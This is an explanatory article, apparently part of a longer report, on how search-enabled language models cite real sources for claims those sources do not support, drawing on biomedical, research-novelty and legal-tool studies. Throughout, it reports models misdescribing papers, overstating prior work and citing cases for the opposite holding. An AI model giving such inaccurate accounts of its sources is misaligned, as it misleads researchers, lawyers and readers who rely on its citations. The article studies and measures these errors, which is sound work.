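Yes. Misreporting what a real source says becomes the main citation error when models can search, because they rarely invent sources. A model that recalls *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* from memory has to produce the title itself, while a model with search can copy an article's title and link from a list of results. The article therefore almost certainly exists, but it may not contain what the model says it does.

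### What search changes

A model with search writes a query, receives a list of documents with short excerpts, opens some of them, and writes an answer that cites sources for its claims. Each source has an identifier, such as a web link, a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a PMID (a record number in the medical database PubMed). Even after finding a good source, the model may rely on the excerpt alone, misread the document, cite the identifier of a neighbouring result, or add a detail from memory.

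*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a laboratory's own collection of papers. Ordinary software, not a language model, looks up the identifiers in databases, so the lookup can't return an invented one. In a test with 300 references to papers that don't exist, the assistant never fabricated a citation to the collection. The model can still make up a DOI before the lookup, so the software flags any DOI that appeared in neither the user's request nor an earlier result.

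The assistant must also quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found nothing. In about 9% of the answers it gave, it quoted a real sentence but misread it, so a claim can be wrong even when its source and quotation are right.

### Existence first, then support

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. Jeong gave three open models ten search tools and unsolved biomedical questions to answer, then checked whether each identifier in their output led to a real record. For those that did, a judge model rated whether the record's title and abstract supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. The support score leaves out invented identifiers, just as the content hallucination rate leaves out wrong titles.

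Of 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to sources that don't exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary database failures as missing records. Of the citations to real sources, 15.9% didn't support the claim as judged by GLM-5.1, and 10.6% as judged by Claude Opus 4.7. Even at the lower rate, about 500 citations don't support their claims, compared with about 35 that are invented.

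| Model tested | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged by GLM-5.1 | Unsupporting, by GLM-5.1 | Unsupporting, by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

GLM-5.1 did worst on both measures. Its support score of 56.7% is based on only 97 citations, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 66%, so it was clearly worse than the other two models but by an uncertain amount. GLM-5.1 barely affects the pooled rate because DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the judged citations. Weighting the three models equally would raise that rate from 15.9% to 30%. As a judge, GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus on the other two models' citations but more lenient on its own.

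GLM-5.1 also cited sources much less often than the others. Its citation rate on 1,969 questions was 3.9%, compared with 38.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Each model's support score therefore covers a different set of claims, the same selection problem that arises when two models recall different titles.

The rates also depend heavily on whether partial support counts as a failure. GLM-5.1 judged that 37.4% of real citations fully supported their claims and that another 46.7% partly did. Opus put the partial group at 28.1%. Counting partial support as a failure raises the unsupporting share to 63% under GLM-5.1's judgments and about 39% under Opus's. Many of these partial cases would probably be content errors under the strict definition, since part of the claim isn't in the source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example in which an answer cites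 a real and relevant rule of appellate procedure for a 30-day deadline but states the deadline too broadly.

A small preliminary human check adds to the doubt about the exact figures. People without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judges did. Their agreement with the judges was 0.29 and 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the two judges' agreement with each other was 0.755. The judges' reliance on abstracts doesn't seem to explain the failures, because judging 149 citations against the full text gave a similar rate of 16.1%.

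Jeong found no detectable link between an answer having a citation that didn't support its claim and the answer failing a separate test of whether it cited real evidence. Of the answers that had such a citation but passed the test, 73% also had a citation that did support its claim. A reader who checks one citation and finds it sound therefore can't assume that the next one is.

### The right claim with the wrong paper

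One of Jeong's examples concerns the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. A model reported that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, and it cited a PMID. That PMID belongs to a real article, an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial in its text, so only the identifier was wrong.

This is the mirror image of a recalled document with the right title and wrong content. Here are both errors in the case of the Tarnbeck footbridge:

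| Claim | Link to *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* | Link to *The Ferry Bridge at Colby* |
|---|---|---|
| The Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1931 | Supported | Unsupported, because the link is wrong |
| The Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1937 | Unsupported, because the claim is wrong | Unsupported, because both are wrong |

A support score gives the same result for all three faulty combinations. Jeong calls them all "wrong-paper" citations, which fits the vaccine example but is misleading when the model cited the right paper and misdescribed it. The published rates don't show how common each error is.

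To separate them, a grader must determine which document the citation was meant to identify, as with references that mix details of two real works. If the answer names a trial or title, the grader can compare that name with the record behind the identifier and, if they differ, should check the claim against the named document. If the answer gives only an identifier, the grader can search the model's other results for one that supports the claim.

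The two errors need different corrections. An editor can fix the vaccine citation by replacing its number, but to correct a misdescription of a paper, the editor has to change the claim. Readers are also more likely to notice the wrong link, since a paper about eyes is obviously not the source of a figure about vaccines. A misdescribed paper is on the right subject, so a reader who only glances at it may not notice the error.

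Wrong identifiers are harder to catch inside an automated system. Fischer and colleagues consider the worst case to be a DOI that leads to the wrong paper. The assistant then reads that paper, quotes it accurately and passes every check. A person reading the log would notice a wrong title, but few would recognise a wrong DOI.

### Relevant papers with overstated findings

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) studies the case in which a model cites a real, relevant paper but exaggerates what it covers. A researcher asks a model with search whether anyone has already studied a question. In one example, the researcher asked whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had substantially been done and cited a paper on simulating privacy decisions. But that paper tested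 other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

Zyskind graded each cited paper by how much of the research question it covers:

| Grade | How the paper relates to the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Has nothing to do with it |
| 1 | Shares only its topic |
| 2 | Leaves more than one core part uncovered |
| 3 | Matches it except for a single core part |
| 4 | Fully answers it |

The core parts are the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design. Two models read each answer and recorded the grade it implied for the paper, and GPT-6 Astra graded the paper without seeing the answer. A claim counted as wrong if the answer implied a grade of 3 or 4 and GPT-6 Astra gave the paper 2 or less.

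Zyskind altered questions that real papers answer, to control how far each question was from published work. Three models made 138 wrong claims on questions that had two parts altered or were moved to a distant field, and 109 of those claims were about the source paper, the one that had answered the original question. When papers differed from the question in several core parts, the models described the source paper as a near match 48% of the time and other papers 6% of the time.

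In 135 of the 138 cases, the cited paper earned a grade of 2, so the models were citing related work and overstating it by a grade or two. This is a milder error than swapping one bridge designer for another, because the models weren't misquoting the papers' results. It can still mislead a researcher into thinking that the work has been done.

The same models then checked the cited papers separately, nearly always with the full text. For questions with one altered part, they rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims (87%) and kept 230 of the 245 correct ones (94%). The pattern was similar for unaltered questions from newly accepted conference papers, where 34 of 43 near-match claims were wrong and the models rejected 31 of those 34.

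This suggests that the models could usually judge the papers correctly but didn't do so when writing the answer. However, a model may have seen only an abstract or excerpt when it wrote the answer, so the extra text could explain part of the improvement. AI models also did all the grading, and Astra was both a grader and one of the systems tested. Leaving out Astra's answers made little difference on the conference-paper questions, where the other systems rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims.

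Memory also affected answers that models were supposed to base on supplied papers. Zyskind replaced the closest paper in the list with one that shared only the topic, and measured how often models still implied that an open question was partly answered. The share of such answers fell by 47 percentage points when the model didn't remember the removed paper, but by only 14 when it did.

### Real cases with the wrong holding

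A similar problem affects legal research, although LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three commercial research tools with search, and GPT-4 without it, on 202 legal queries between March and May 2024. Its definition of hallucination covers false statements and correct statements whose cited source doesn't support them. For example, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* for the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as a hallucination, because that case isn't about marriage.

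By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI had about the same overall rate as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among complete responses, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and nearly 50% for Ask Practical Law AI.

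The researchers distinguished invented cases from misdescribed ones in their definitions but didn't publish separate counts. Their examples suggest that the tools mostly misdescribed real cases. None of the ten faulty Westlaw responses they printed contains an invented case, though one describes a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In another, Westlaw's tool stated that returning the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as returning part of the money and cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite.

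*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes the same error when citing this study. It says the study found fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses. The study exists and the percentages are right, but they cover every kind of false or unsupported statement, not just fabricated citations.

These rates describe products from 2024, and later evidence comes from different settings. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). A single brief can't show how often the tool makes mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database of court matters listed 2,203 matters by October 2026, and that in 933 of them (42%) someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. The database doesn't record whether the tools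 were searching for sources.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often eight generations of ChatGPT models invented cases or gave mismatched case names in legal documents. The rate fell from around 25% of citations for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The figures exclude real cases that the models misdescribed, and they cover general chatbots, not legal research tools.

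Liu and colleagues also checked 300 answers from an earlier test of cued recall, in which older models received a case's citation and had to state its main holding. Only 42 of the 300 were correct. The sample may not be representative, but it shows how badly a model can describe even a real case.

Demir tested for this error with multiple-choice questions. Each question quoted a court opinion that cites a case, and the model had to choose what the cited case held. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. A model is in a similar position when its search tool fails to return the right source.

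### What carries over to recall from memory

The two-stage score also applies to citation, where the first stage checks whether the source exists and the second checks whether it supports the claim. In Jeong's audit, about 84% of citations (99.3% × 84.1%) were real and at least partly supported the claim, according to the GLM-5.1 judge, but only about 37% were real and fully supported it. When models can search, close to 100% of the sources they cite exist, so nearly all the differences between systems come from how well the sources support the claims. When models recall documents from memory, both title and content accuracy can vary widely.

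These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a citation is usually attached to one claim, while a recalled document contains many. With 10.6% of citations failing to support their claims, an answer with five citations would have a 43% chance of containing at least one such error if the errors were independent. The 43% figure is more comparable to a content hallucination rate for whole documents.

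The causes differ too. A model recalling a document may never have stored the text, may need a better cue, or may be guessing to fill a gap. A model with search can fail even when the right text is in its prompt. To find likely causes, the legal study compared each tool's answers with the documents it retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. More training on the documents might help a model recall them, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the errors Westlaw's tool makes about cases it has already retrieved.

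Rereading the source is a promising remedy only when the model has access to it. Zyskind used each model's separate checks to build a corrected answer from a template, which raised the share of open questions that Astra plainly described as open from 8% to 95%. Asking models to state their judgment first helped much less, raising the average across six systems from 52% to 63% when all of them received the same papers. A closed-book model asked to check its recalled version of the Tarnbeck article can only consult its memory again. If a grader supplies the article, the model may correct the opening date, but the test then measures reading instead of recall.

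Automated checking can raise many false alarms even when the source is available. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and asked it to find errors they had planted in court briefs, along with real misstatements of holdings from the earlier test. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong.

A model with search may also answer without using it. On Jeong's harder questions, GLM-5.1 gave 65% of its answers without searching, and DeepSeek-V4 gave 62%. Most of the identifiers GLM-5.1 invented were clinical trial registration numbers, which its output attributed to its training knowledge. An evaluator therefore needs the search log as well as the answer to tell whether a false citation came from a misread source or from memory.
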